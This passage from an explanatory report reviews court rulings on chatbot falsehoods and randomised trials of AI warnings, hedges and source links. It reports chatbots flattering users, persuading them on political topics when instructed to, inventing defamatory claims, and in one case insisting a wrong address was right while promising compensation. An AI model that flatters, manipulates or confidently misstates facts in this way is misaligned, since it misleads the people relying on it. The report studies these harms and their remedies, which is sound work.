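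SB 243 also requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, which is closer to a "may contain" label. Like a PAL, this notice warns of possible harm to some users. It doesn't specify the harm or which minors are at risk, so a parent learns less from it than from "may contain peanut", which names the allergen. Both states also require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis service, so the notices are not the only safeguard.

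### When companies answer for their chatbots

Most of the duties above concern what a company must disclose. A person harmed by a false answer usually has to rely on older law about negligence, misleading statements or defamation.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to the page that explained this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. Blanchard and colleagues recount that a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's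 website against another.

A German appeal court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, took a similar view in 2026. A chatbot on a cosmetic clinic's website had described two doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court held the doctors responsible whatever data had gone into the chatbot, but allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The law firm thinks the two cases suggest that courts may in effect hold companies strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, for what their website chatbots tell customers.

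*Walters v. OpenAI* went the other way in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit. It invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, describes three grounds on which the court dismissed the claim:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact without trying to verify it.
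- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, either through negligence or through the "actual malice" that American law requires when a public figure sues.
- Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damages, and the law gave him no other kind to claim.

Warnings helped OpenAI on the first two grounds. Riehl had seen repeated notices that ChatGPT could be wrong. A commentary from the think tank AEI notes that he also received much more specific warnings that ChatGPT could not open the link he had given it and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. Riehl knew from experience that the system made things up, and within 90 minutes he knew it had done so here. The case is therefore little evidence of how a court would treat a novice who saw only the line under the chat box.

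The third ground would have defeated Walters even if OpenAI had shown no warning. Goldman thinks the lawsuit is too weak to offer much guidance, but adds that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, lawsuits over AI falsehoods have no future. Before the ruling, in a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits to not knowing whether a story is true and then tells it anyway. He argued that "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" should not be enough to avoid liability.

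#### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A Munich court came close to accepting that argument a year later. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had said a publishing house was known for dubious practices and subscription traps. The overview had confused the publisher with other companies, and none of the pages it linked to made that connection. On 28 May 2026 the court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed statements. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but finds it unusual that the court held Google directly liable.

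Google's lawyers argued that people could follow the links and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but held that people are not normally excused for a statement just because others could disprove it through further research (LG München I, 2026). It drew on earlier German cases about readers who see only a newspaper's front page. It also observed that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links.

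Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome the decision as the accountability that AI companies need. But the court did not decide what legal effect a clear warning would have had. It noted that the text did not hint that it could be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it. Google could add such a hint and argue that the next case is different.

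The summary did carry the heading "Übersicht mit KI" ("AI overview"), an origin label of the kind Article 50 requires, but the court evidently did not regard it as a warning about errors. The judgment is only an interim injunction from a court of first instance. It barred Google from repeating the statements but did not award damages. German law does not require fault for such an injunction.

#### Other rulings in 2026

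A Chinese court gave more weight to notices. A user had asked an AI app about university admissions and received the wrong address for a campus. When the user challenged the address, the app generated a reply saying that it was right and promising 100,000 yuan if it was not. The user sued for damages, but the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026, according to Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* explains that the court applied a test of fault, and that the provider's reminders to users that the app could make mistakes counted in its favour.

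In the United States, Google failed in July 2026 to end a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements from its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The decision doesn't settle whether Google is liable, but it lets the case continue and suggests that *Walters* has not ruled out such claims.

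### Why a notice can pay even if nobody heeds it

The rulings differ partly because the courts were deciding different questions. Where liability depends on fault, a court looks at what the company did, including any warnings it gave. OpenAI's law firm, Gibson Dunn, presents the company's efforts to warn users as part of the proof that it was not even negligent. No one had to show how many users checked an answer because of those warnings.

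To use invented figures, suppose a company expects ten lawsuits a year, each of which would cost it $1 million if it lost. If it would lose three without a notice and only one with a notice, the notice saves it $2 million a year. The company therefore has a financial reason to add the notice even if no user ever checks an answer because of it.

Suppose a blunter warning would make many users check the AI's answers and so prevent two of the ten lawsuits. With the same one-in-ten chance of losing each case, the company would expect to pay $0.8 million instead of $1 million. If the blunter warning also drove away customers worth $5 million, the company would keep the mild one. This calculation leaves out users whom the blunter warning would have protected from a harmful answer but who would never have sued.

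Food makers who print unnecessary PALs to reduce legal risk face a similar incentive. This incentive may also help explain why AI companies kept the line under the chat box but dropped medical disclaimers inside answers, since a company can easily point a judge to a fixed line that users tend to overlook. This is a guess about motives, and *Walters* weakens it, because the cautions inside the answers also helped OpenAI in that case.

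Admitting in a notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes carried little legal risk for OpenAI, at least in the Georgia court, though a company might fear that such a notice would be used as evidence that it knew its product was faulty. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would produce falsehoods. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful the company was, which is strict liability and not negligence.

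Under strict liability, a company has to pay for harm whatever its notice says, so it benefits only from warnings that actually prevent harm and has more reason to fix the fault itself. The EU is moving in this direction for injuries and damaged property. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. According to its preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. But strict liability may also lead companies to refuse to answer useful questions, because they must pay for every error.

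California has taken a smaller step with AB 316, which bars companies from defending themselves by claiming that an AI caused the harm autonomously. But DLA Piper notes that they can still present evidence of comparative fault, meaning that someone else was partly to blame. A company could try to argue that a user who saw its "check important info" disclaimer and did not check should bear part of the loss.

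That argument is weaker if the company's advertising encouraged the user to trust the product. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the same organisation often writes both the disclaimer and the marketing. They cite the American company DoNotPay, which had to pay $193,000 after promoting its chatbot, without evidence, as the equivalent of a human lawyer.

Growing trust in AI may weaken disclaimers as well. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects people to check less as AI becomes more accurate and more popular, whatever notices they see. A court could then find it harder to hold that a reasonable user would not take an answer as fact, and the same notice as in *Walters* would protect the company less.

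None of these rulings concerned a user who saw a clear warning, relied on the answer anyway and came to physical harm. A case in the Californian courts may come closer. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). If OpenAI relies on its disclaimers, the court may have to decide whether a sick person who reads "check important info" can reasonably be expected to check it.

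## Randomised trials of general AI warnings

Randomised trials are the best way to find out how a line such as "check important info" affects the people who read it. A court needs to know this when it asks whether a user should have heeded the line. In June 2026 Blanchard and colleagues listed 18 studies of how people handle AI advice and concluded that general warnings had "the weakest and most mixed effects", although they were among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt.

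Only three of those 18 studies tested a general warning or disclaimer, so the conclusion rests on little evidence. One of the three found that a disclaimer helped people on one of two tasks, but the review omits this result. The review also does not cover two larger trials from 2026, which had conflicting results.

### ChatGPT's own wording

Kıyak and colleagues gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. Every case included signs of both, so neither was clearly wrong. After choosing one, the students read feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other, and could then change their answer. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's standard warning, prominently displayed.

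Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis in 15.9 percent of cases, and those who did not see it in 15.3 percent. But the trial was too small to show that the warning has no effect. The odds ratio for a change with the warning compared with no warning was 1.09 (95 percent confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). Given the 15.3 percent rate without the warning, that interval corresponds to a rate of about 8 to 32 percent with it. The results are therefore consistent with a warning that halves or doubles the influence of ChatGPT's advice, and do not justify the word "fail" in the paper's title.

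The students also gave the advice little weight. Weight of advice is measured from 0, when people ignore the advice, to 1, when they adopt it completely. The students averaged 0.15, half the 0.30 found in earlier experiments on advice-taking. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that a warning could hardly reduce it further. This is plausible, but testing it would require a more trusting group. Someone without medical training who asks a chatbot about two medicines may trust it far more than these students did, so a warning could have more effect.

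Since neither diagnosis was clearly wrong, the trial can't show whether the warning protects people from errors. The warning may have made some students think harder. Among those who kept their original diagnosis, 60 percent of warned students explained why they disagreed with the chatbot, compared with 51 percent of unwarned students, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

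*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested the same warning on readers of a misleading article. The researchers had ChatGPT 3.5 write a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting everyone. In the first of two experiments, 603 Americans read either this article or an unrelated one, then rated how far they agreed with seven statements about the theory. People who read the misleading article agreed more, and showing them ChatGPT's disclaimer afterwards made no significant difference. The data were almost six times as likely if the disclaimer had no effect on agreement as if it had one, which counts as moderate evidence of no effect. For general trust in AI, the figure was only 1.6, which is too weak to tell whether the disclaimer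 lowered trust.

These readers saw the disclaimer only after finishing the article, whereas the line under a chat box stays on screen throughout. A longer, 174-word warning shown before the article, explaining that AI can pick up human biases and make false claims, did little better. It lowered readers' general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce their agreement with the article. In the second experiment, with 620 new participants, agreement was a quarter of a standard deviation lower in the group shown a 301-word version (d = 0.25), but this small difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.07).

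A correction after the article did significantly reduce agreement (d = 0.36). It told readers that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The warning alone had no significant effect, but the difference between the warning and the correction was not significant either. Only people who received both agreed about as little as those who had not read the misleading article.

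Spearing and colleagues suspect that the warning alone made readers more sceptical of AI without giving them enough knowledge of economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. A layperson who asks a chatbot about two medicines is in a similar position.

An average result can also hide differences between groups. Spearing and colleagues describe an experiment by Kreps and others with a disclaimer about misleading, AI-generated content in news stories. Among Democrats, the disclaimer reduced the credibility of a story that suited their politics but not of one that didn't. Among Republicans, it did the opposite.

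### The appropriate reliance ratio

A drop in over-reliance can mean better judgment, or simply less reliance on any advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used a measure that can tell the difference. They took only the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's advice, and counted advice as good if following it would improve the answer. They then calculated:

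appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often, as they would if they decided by coin toss. A higher ratio means that they are better at telling the two apart.

Suppose, using invented figures, that people follow 60 percent of good advice and 40 percent of bad advice without a warning, and 48 percent and 32 percent with one. The warning has made them a fifth less likely to follow either kind, so they are still 1.5 times as likely to follow good advice as bad. For every 100 pieces of good advice and 100 of bad, they follow 12 fewer good pieces and 8 fewer bad ones. A company could still report the one-fifth fall in over-reliance as a success.

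Bo and colleagues asked 400 online workers to answer two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in two photographed jars. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o, then answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers controlled the advice so that it was good and bad about equally often. One group saw the same disclaimer after every piece of advice, reminding them to verify the information because the chatbot might not know their full situation. Two other groups saw more elaborate interventions.

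The table compares the group without a disclaimer with the group that had one. For the jars, Bo and colleagues defined three levels of following the advice, based on how far a person's second estimate moved towards it.

| Task | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% | 1.17 → 1.62 |
| Jars, any movement | 91% → 91% | 85% → 78% | 1.07 → 1.17 |
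| Jars, more than halfway | 80% → 74% | 61% → 53% | 1.32 → 1.38 |
| Jars, almost all the way | 47% → 39% | 32% → 21% | 1.45 → 1.91 |

On the logic questions, the disclaimer group followed more of the good advice and less of the bad, and its ratio was significantly higher (p = 0.04). Neither of the more elaborate interventions significantly improved the ratio on either task. On the jar task, none of the three increases with the disclaimer was statistically significant. People who saw the disclaimer were less likely to almost completely adopt bad estimates, but they also seemed less likely to adopt good ones, much as in the invented example.

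The result for the logic questions is encouraging but weak. Bo and colleagues compared three interventions with the control group and, as they had announced in advance, did not adjust for the number of tests. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by three, giving 0.12, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The better ratio did not lead to significantly more correct answers. Across all groups, people got 36 percent of the logic questions right alone and 46 percent with advice. They would have reached 62 percent if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice when one of them was right.

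It's also unclear how the disclaimer worked. It told people to verify the advice, but the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources, so they could only reconsider it themselves, and they spent little extra time doing so. Only in the disclaimer group did confidence on the logic questions rise less after people followed bad advice than after they followed good advice, which is one sign that the disclaimer improved their judgment.

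The set-up probably made people more careful than usual. They had to work out their own answer before seeing the AI's, whereas many people ask a chatbot straight away. They also saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues caution that people who see it for months may stop noticing it.

### Banners about a flattering chatbot

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reported experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning could counter this.

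Each of their 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own life, such as having excluded someone, in an eight-turn chat. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner above the chat, while the others saw one of three:

- The basic banner said "This chatbot is AI, not human".
- The flattery banner said that the chatbot was AI and might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
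- The harm banner added that this had been shown to damage people's relationships and well-being.

The basic banner had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured. The other two banners lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals (d = 0.16 to 0.18) and in its competence (d = 0.11). People also found the chatbot less objective and were less inclined to use it again. These effects are small, but they show that many participants noticed and understood these banners.

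To measure the chatbot's influence, the researchers asked people whether they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, make amends or change something about themselves. They planned to treat d = 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter, enough to put the average person in the warned group at about the 56th percentile of the unwarned group. They would conclude that a banner worked if the whole 95 percent confidence interval was above zero, and that it had no meaningful benefit only if the upper end of the interval was below 0.15.

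The table applies this rule to each result. Positive numbers mean that the banner reduced the chatbot's influence.

| Banner | Outcome | Effect (d) | 95% interval | Conclusion under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Feeling in the right | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.15 | Borderline |
| Basic | Willingness to repair | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 | No meaningful benefit |
| Flattery | Feeling in the right | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 | Inconclusive |
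| Flattery | Willingness to repair | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 | Inconclusive |
| Harm | Feeling in the right | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 | Inconclusive |
| Harm | Willingness to repair | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.09 | No meaningful benefit |

Only two of the six results clearly meet the researchers' standard for no meaningful benefit. The two more explicit banners could still have made people slightly less sure they were in the right. But no interval extends beyond 0.20, so the trial makes a large benefit unlikely. The abstract's cautious wording, that the labels do "not reliably reduce" the chatbot's influence, fits these numbers better than the title does.

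Ibrahim and colleagues see a gap between how people perceive an AI and how much it influences them, but the evidence for it is uneven. The harm banner lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's sense of being in the right by 0.09. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but the two are so similar in size that this does not show that the banner affected one more than the other. The gap is clearer for willingness to repair the conflict, on which the harm banner had almost no effect.

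The researchers suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood and cared for, and none of the banners significantly changed that feeling. People may also accept that chatbots flatter others while doubting that chatbots flatter them. The trial cannot show how much of the harm from flattery a banner would undo, because it had no comparison group who talked to a chatbot that did not take their side.

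Other research casts doubt on warnings about flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. PPC Land reports that in a simulation led by MIT researchers, agreeable chatbots could push even perfectly rational users into confident false beliefs, and warning them did not solve the problem. The simulation had no human participants, so it shows that this is possible under its assumptions but not how often it happens.

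A banner that stopped people from using a sycophantic chatbot could also do harm. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the standard model was measurably sycophantic, but its advice still made people more accurate on average when there was a right answer. If a warning had led them to ignore that advice, they would probably have made worse decisions.

### A warning that reduced political persuasion

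General warnings reduced AI's influence in two experiments on political opinions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) asked 3,208 Americans for their views, mostly on scales from 0 to 100. Each person then talked to a chatbot instructed to change those views, and answered the same questions again. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 to discuss housing policy. The second used Grok 4.5 to discuss one of 15 political topics.

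Before the conversation, some participants read that AI models sometimes make honest mistakes but "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information". They also read that people can prompt a model to persuade or manipulate, and that the model may emphasise one side of an issue. This warning is general because everyone in the group saw the same text, whatever the chatbot went on to say. But it is more specific than "can make mistakes" because it describes a particular danger and how it arises.

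The general warning reduced the change in people's views by about 46 percent (95 percent confidence interval 33 to 58 percent). In the second experiment, another group also learned which position the chatbot would argue for, but this made no significant further difference.

The general warning had a modest absolute effect, reducing persuasion on the 100-point scale by 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, where the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). Combining both experiments and both types of warning gives a reduction of 2.1 points. Without a warning, people's views moved by an average of 8.4 points, so the reduction is a quarter of that change, not half. The two calculations differ because persuasion varied widely between topics and each method weights the topics differently. It is therefore less certain that the warning halved persuasion than that it reduced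 it.

These results may differ from those of Ibrahim and colleagues because one chatbot disagreed with most participants and the other agreed with them. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot argued against most participants' starting position, so the warning gave them a reason to keep a view they already held. The flattering chatbot supported what people had done, so heeding the banner meant admitting they might be in the wrong. No experiment here tested this explanation directly.

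Some participants may also have reported a smaller change than they felt, because they had just read about manipulation and did not want to look gullible. The first experiment offers limited protection against this, because its main result is an average of five measures, and only one was a choice of which of two charities should receive $100. The other four were questions about opinions.

The warning did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI as a whole, which fell by 0.8 points. Spearing and colleagues found the reverse, as trust fell but influence did not drop significantly.

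In these experiments, the chatbot was trying to persuade people in every conversation, so the warning was always justified. This is like testing a "may contain peanut" label only on biscuits that contain peanut. The experiments can't show how the warning would affect people whose chatbot is giving them balanced or accurate information. Chatbots have also talked people out of conspiracy theories, and a warning that weakened this effect would do some harm. Orchinik and Rand call for research on that question and caution that warnings may affect factual beliefs differently from political attitudes. In an experiment by Puppart and Aru that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, a short lesson about AI did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

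### Reminding lonely users that a companion is not human

According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that the reminders New York and California require in companion chatbots could do harm even if people notice and understand them.

In several studies, people in relationships with chatbots knew that their companion was not human and became strongly attached anyway. Some may confide in a chatbot because it is a machine and will not judge them or gossip. Confiding in a companion tends to deepen attachment, so a reminder that the chatbot is not human could strengthen the bond that the reminder is meant to weaken.

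The reminders could also cause distress. Some people who get emotional support from a chatbot are sad that it isn't human. Reminding a lonely person that their only source of support is a machine may make them lonelier. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that, in the most extreme case, a reminder could encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. They point to a young person who expressed this wish in a final message before dying by suicide.

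There is fairly direct evidence that users already know they are talking to a machine, which weakens the case for reminding them. The evidence that reminders cause harm is indirect. People can be sad that a companion is not human without a reminder making them sadder, and the final message does not show that a reminder contributed to the death. To find out whether reminders cause distress, researchers would have to compare similar users who do and do not receive them.

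Ibrahim and colleagues made such a comparison for ordinary conversations. The banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" did not significantly change how understood or cared for people felt, so it does not seem to have upset the average participant. But participants talked to an unfamiliar chatbot only once, and a reminder may have a different effect on someone who has confided in the same companion every night for a year.

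Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not oppose all reminders. They think the risk depends on the conversation and call for research on when to show a reminder and when to pause it. A fixed three-hour timer would show the same notice to a user planning a holiday and to one who has just described feeling alone.

### Older models and stronger ones

Most of these trials used models that newer ones have since replaced. Spearing and colleagues used text from ChatGPT 3.5, Bo and colleagues used GPT-4o, as did Ibrahim and colleagues, and Orchinik and Rand used GPT-4.1 and the more recent Grok 4.5. The age of the models matters less than in a test of AI accuracy, because the trials measured how people responded to a warning, and people have changed less than the models. The researchers also largely decided what the AI would argue and how often it would be wrong.

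Some evidence suggests that the findings extend to other models. Orchinik and Rand found no significant differences in the warning's effect across their topics and experiments, although the two experiments differed in more than the model. Other models also flatter users. The Decoder reports that people approved of a user's actions 39 percent of the time, while all eleven models in one comparison did so at least 38 percentage points more often. In three other experiments with about 3,000 people, chatbots instructed to validate users made users' political beliefs more extreme and more certain. The researchers used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini as well as GPT-4o, according to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*. Flattery by newer models can influence people too, but these experiments do not show whether a warning would help.

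Stronger models could change the effect of warnings in two ways. If people trust AI more as it improves, a warning could reduce over-reliance more than it could among the sceptical medical students. But the remaining errors may be harder to spot, so people who heed the warning and think again may still miss them.

Discouraging people from following advice in general also does more harm when the advice is more accurate. The invented warning described earlier reduced the share of good advice that people followed from 60 to 48 percent, and the share of bad advice from 40 to 32 percent. If people receive 1,000 pieces of advice that differ from their own first answer, and half are good, the warning leads them to reject 60 more good pieces and 40 more bad ones. If a better model gives 950 good pieces and 50 bad ones, the same warning leads them to reject 114 more good pieces and only 4 more bad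 ones.

That could still be worthwhile if one of the four would have led someone to take a dangerous combination of medicines, but it probably would not be for everyday questions. A warning that helps people tell good advice from bad, as the disclaimer seemed to do on the logic questions, would be useful at either level of accuracy.

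## Experiments with more specific cues

A specific cue marks a doubtful answer or names a kind of question that the system often gets wrong. Links to sources instead make any answer quicker to check. Blanchard and colleagues consider targeted cues more promising than general warnings but describe the evidence as limited. Much of it dates from 2023 and 2024 and involves models that have since been replaced.

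### "I'm not sure, but..."

A chatbot can express doubt in the answer itself, where the reader is already looking. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 American online workers, after excluding more than a third of the original responses for poor quality. Each participant could look anything up while answering eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory.

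Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. In one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The third group saw answers without hedges, and the fourth saw no AI answers.

The first-person hedge reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9 to 74.8 percent and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9 to 72.8 percent. The impersonal hedge had smaller effects in the same directions, but only the first-person hedge's effects were statistically significant. People without the AI did best, with 74.2 percent correct, so the first-person hedge prevented most of the loss in accuracy caused by an AI that was wrong half the time. Over-reliance remained common, though. When the AI gave a wrong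 answer with a first-person hedge, people got only 52 percent of the questions right, compared with 65 percent for those who had no AI.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so although a hedge looked like a specific cue, a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The hedges probably helped because they prompted people to check answers elsewhere. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34 percent of hedged answers and 23 percent of unhedged ones. Someone who doubts a correct answer may reject it unless they look it up. Participants in Bo and colleagues' trial of a general disclaimer could not look anything up.

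Participants' accounts of their checking also differed from their behaviour. They said they had relied on their own reading of the AI's linked sources for 64 to 72 percent of answers, depending on the group, but software recorded a click on a link for only 31 to 35 percent. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Hedges should be more useful if they appear where the model is more likely to be wrong. Developers have some basis for placing them, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and on multiple-choice questions these probabilities track accuracy reasonably well. Users normally see only the model's prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model assigns its answer a 46 percent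 chance of being right, while a person who reads its explanation puts the chance at 95 percent.

Their 301 American participants read answers to exam or trivia questions from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' usual explanations and tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy. In the second, 179 people saw explanations that the researchers had varied in length and in how much confidence they expressed. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

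To see what honest wording would do, the researchers selected cases where the stated confidence matched the model's own. In those cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's, and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

This is the best evidence here that a hedge can convey useful information, but it doesn't show whether hedges change behaviour, because participants only estimated probabilities and did not have to check or act on anything. Nobody used a chatbot that consistently matched its wording to its confidence, so it is unclear whether people would learn to trust such wording. The researchers also deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time. People using a more accurate chatbot would see fewer answers that needed a hedge.

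### Describing where a system tends to fail

A warning can also name the kind of task an AI system handles badly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) calls this a behaviour description. One of its examples is a statement that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53 percent of the time.

The researchers recruited 225 online workers for three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Each person did one task and labelled 30 items. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 had help from an AI that the researchers described as 90 percent accurate, and 25 had the same help plus behaviour descriptions. The descriptions appeared on ten of the 30 items, all from two categories where the AI did much worse than usual. Each description gave the AI's accuracy for that item's category.

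The descriptions significantly improved the accuracy of people working with the AI because people corrected more of its mistakes on items with a description and relied on it more on items without one, where it was more accurate. A general warning that lowers reliance everywhere cannot produce the second gain. People's ratings of the AI's trustworthiness and helpfulness did not change significantly, so a survey about trust would not have detected the improvement.

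A description added little on tasks where the AI's mistakes were already obvious, or where people could do no better themselves once they knew it was probably wrong. The second case applies to the person asking about two medicines. A note that the chatbot is often wrong about new medicines would not give them the right answer, but it would be a good reason to ring a pharmacist.

Cabrera and colleagues explain that developers often know about a weakness but cannot easily fix it, because the training data they need are expensive or because fixing one fault causes another. They recommend describing only common or serious failures, since people start to ignore constant alerts.

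It is less clear that naming a subject would work for a chatbot, which answers questions on far more subjects than a bird classifier. None of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed compared a high-risk subject with a lower-risk one, so their review does not show whether people check a medical answer more carefully because it is medical.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

Links to sources make an answer quicker to check, although they don't indicate that anything is wrong with it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. The researchers randomly varied whether the answer included a paragraph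 of explanation, three working links, both or neither.

The first two columns of figures in the table give the results. The last two use them to calculate how many questions people would get right with a chatbot of a given accuracy:

people's accuracy = (share of AI answers that are right × agreement with right answers) + (share that are wrong × disagreement with wrong answers)

| The answer came with | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | People's accuracy if AI is right 50% of the time | People's accuracy if AI is right 90% of the time |
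|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links only | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links alone increased agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that links make answers easier to check, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to judge.

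The best design depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Links alone give the highest accuracy if half of its answers are wrong. If only one in ten is wrong, links with an explanation do best, and an explanation alone also beats links alone, because people follow more of the good advice when they see an explanation. This assumes that people would respond to a more accurate chatbot in the same way, which the experiment did not test.

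People agreed with at least two thirds of the wrong answers in every version. This is partly because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than the right ones.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had links but didn't open them. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not have caused the whole difference. Even the people who opened a link got most of these answers wrong, although the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant links would presumably help less, and might make a false answer look better supported.

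In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people used ChatGPT while explaining their thinking to a researcher. They opened sources 64 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent in the online experiment. Like the allergic shoppers who talked through their choices, they may have been unusually careful.

Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then put the country's population at 213 million and South America's at 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7 percent of the contradictory wrong answers and 83.3 percent of the consistent ones. The researchers did not assign contradictions at random, and all of them came from three of the twelve questions, so people may have agreed less often because those questions were easier. The high rate of agreement with contradictory answers is more striking than the difference.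 Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions, but this would not help with the nine wrong explanations that were consistent.

### Source labels and a reminder for older adults

*Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 200 people aged 60 or over in mainland China. Each participant saw screenshots of a chatbot answering two questions, one about travel or services and the other about sleep and tiredness. Half saw only the answers. The other half also saw source labels below each answer and a short message saying that the answer might be incomplete and advising readers to check authoritative sources or consult a professional.

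On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' stated intention to check the answer averaged 4.41 with the plain screen and 4.72 with the additions, a medium-sized effect (d = 0.50). Their stated willingness to rely on the answer hardly differed, at 5.03 and 4.97. The additions did not significantly affect how well people understood the answers or how easy they found the screen to read, which matters for a group that may struggle with cluttered displays.

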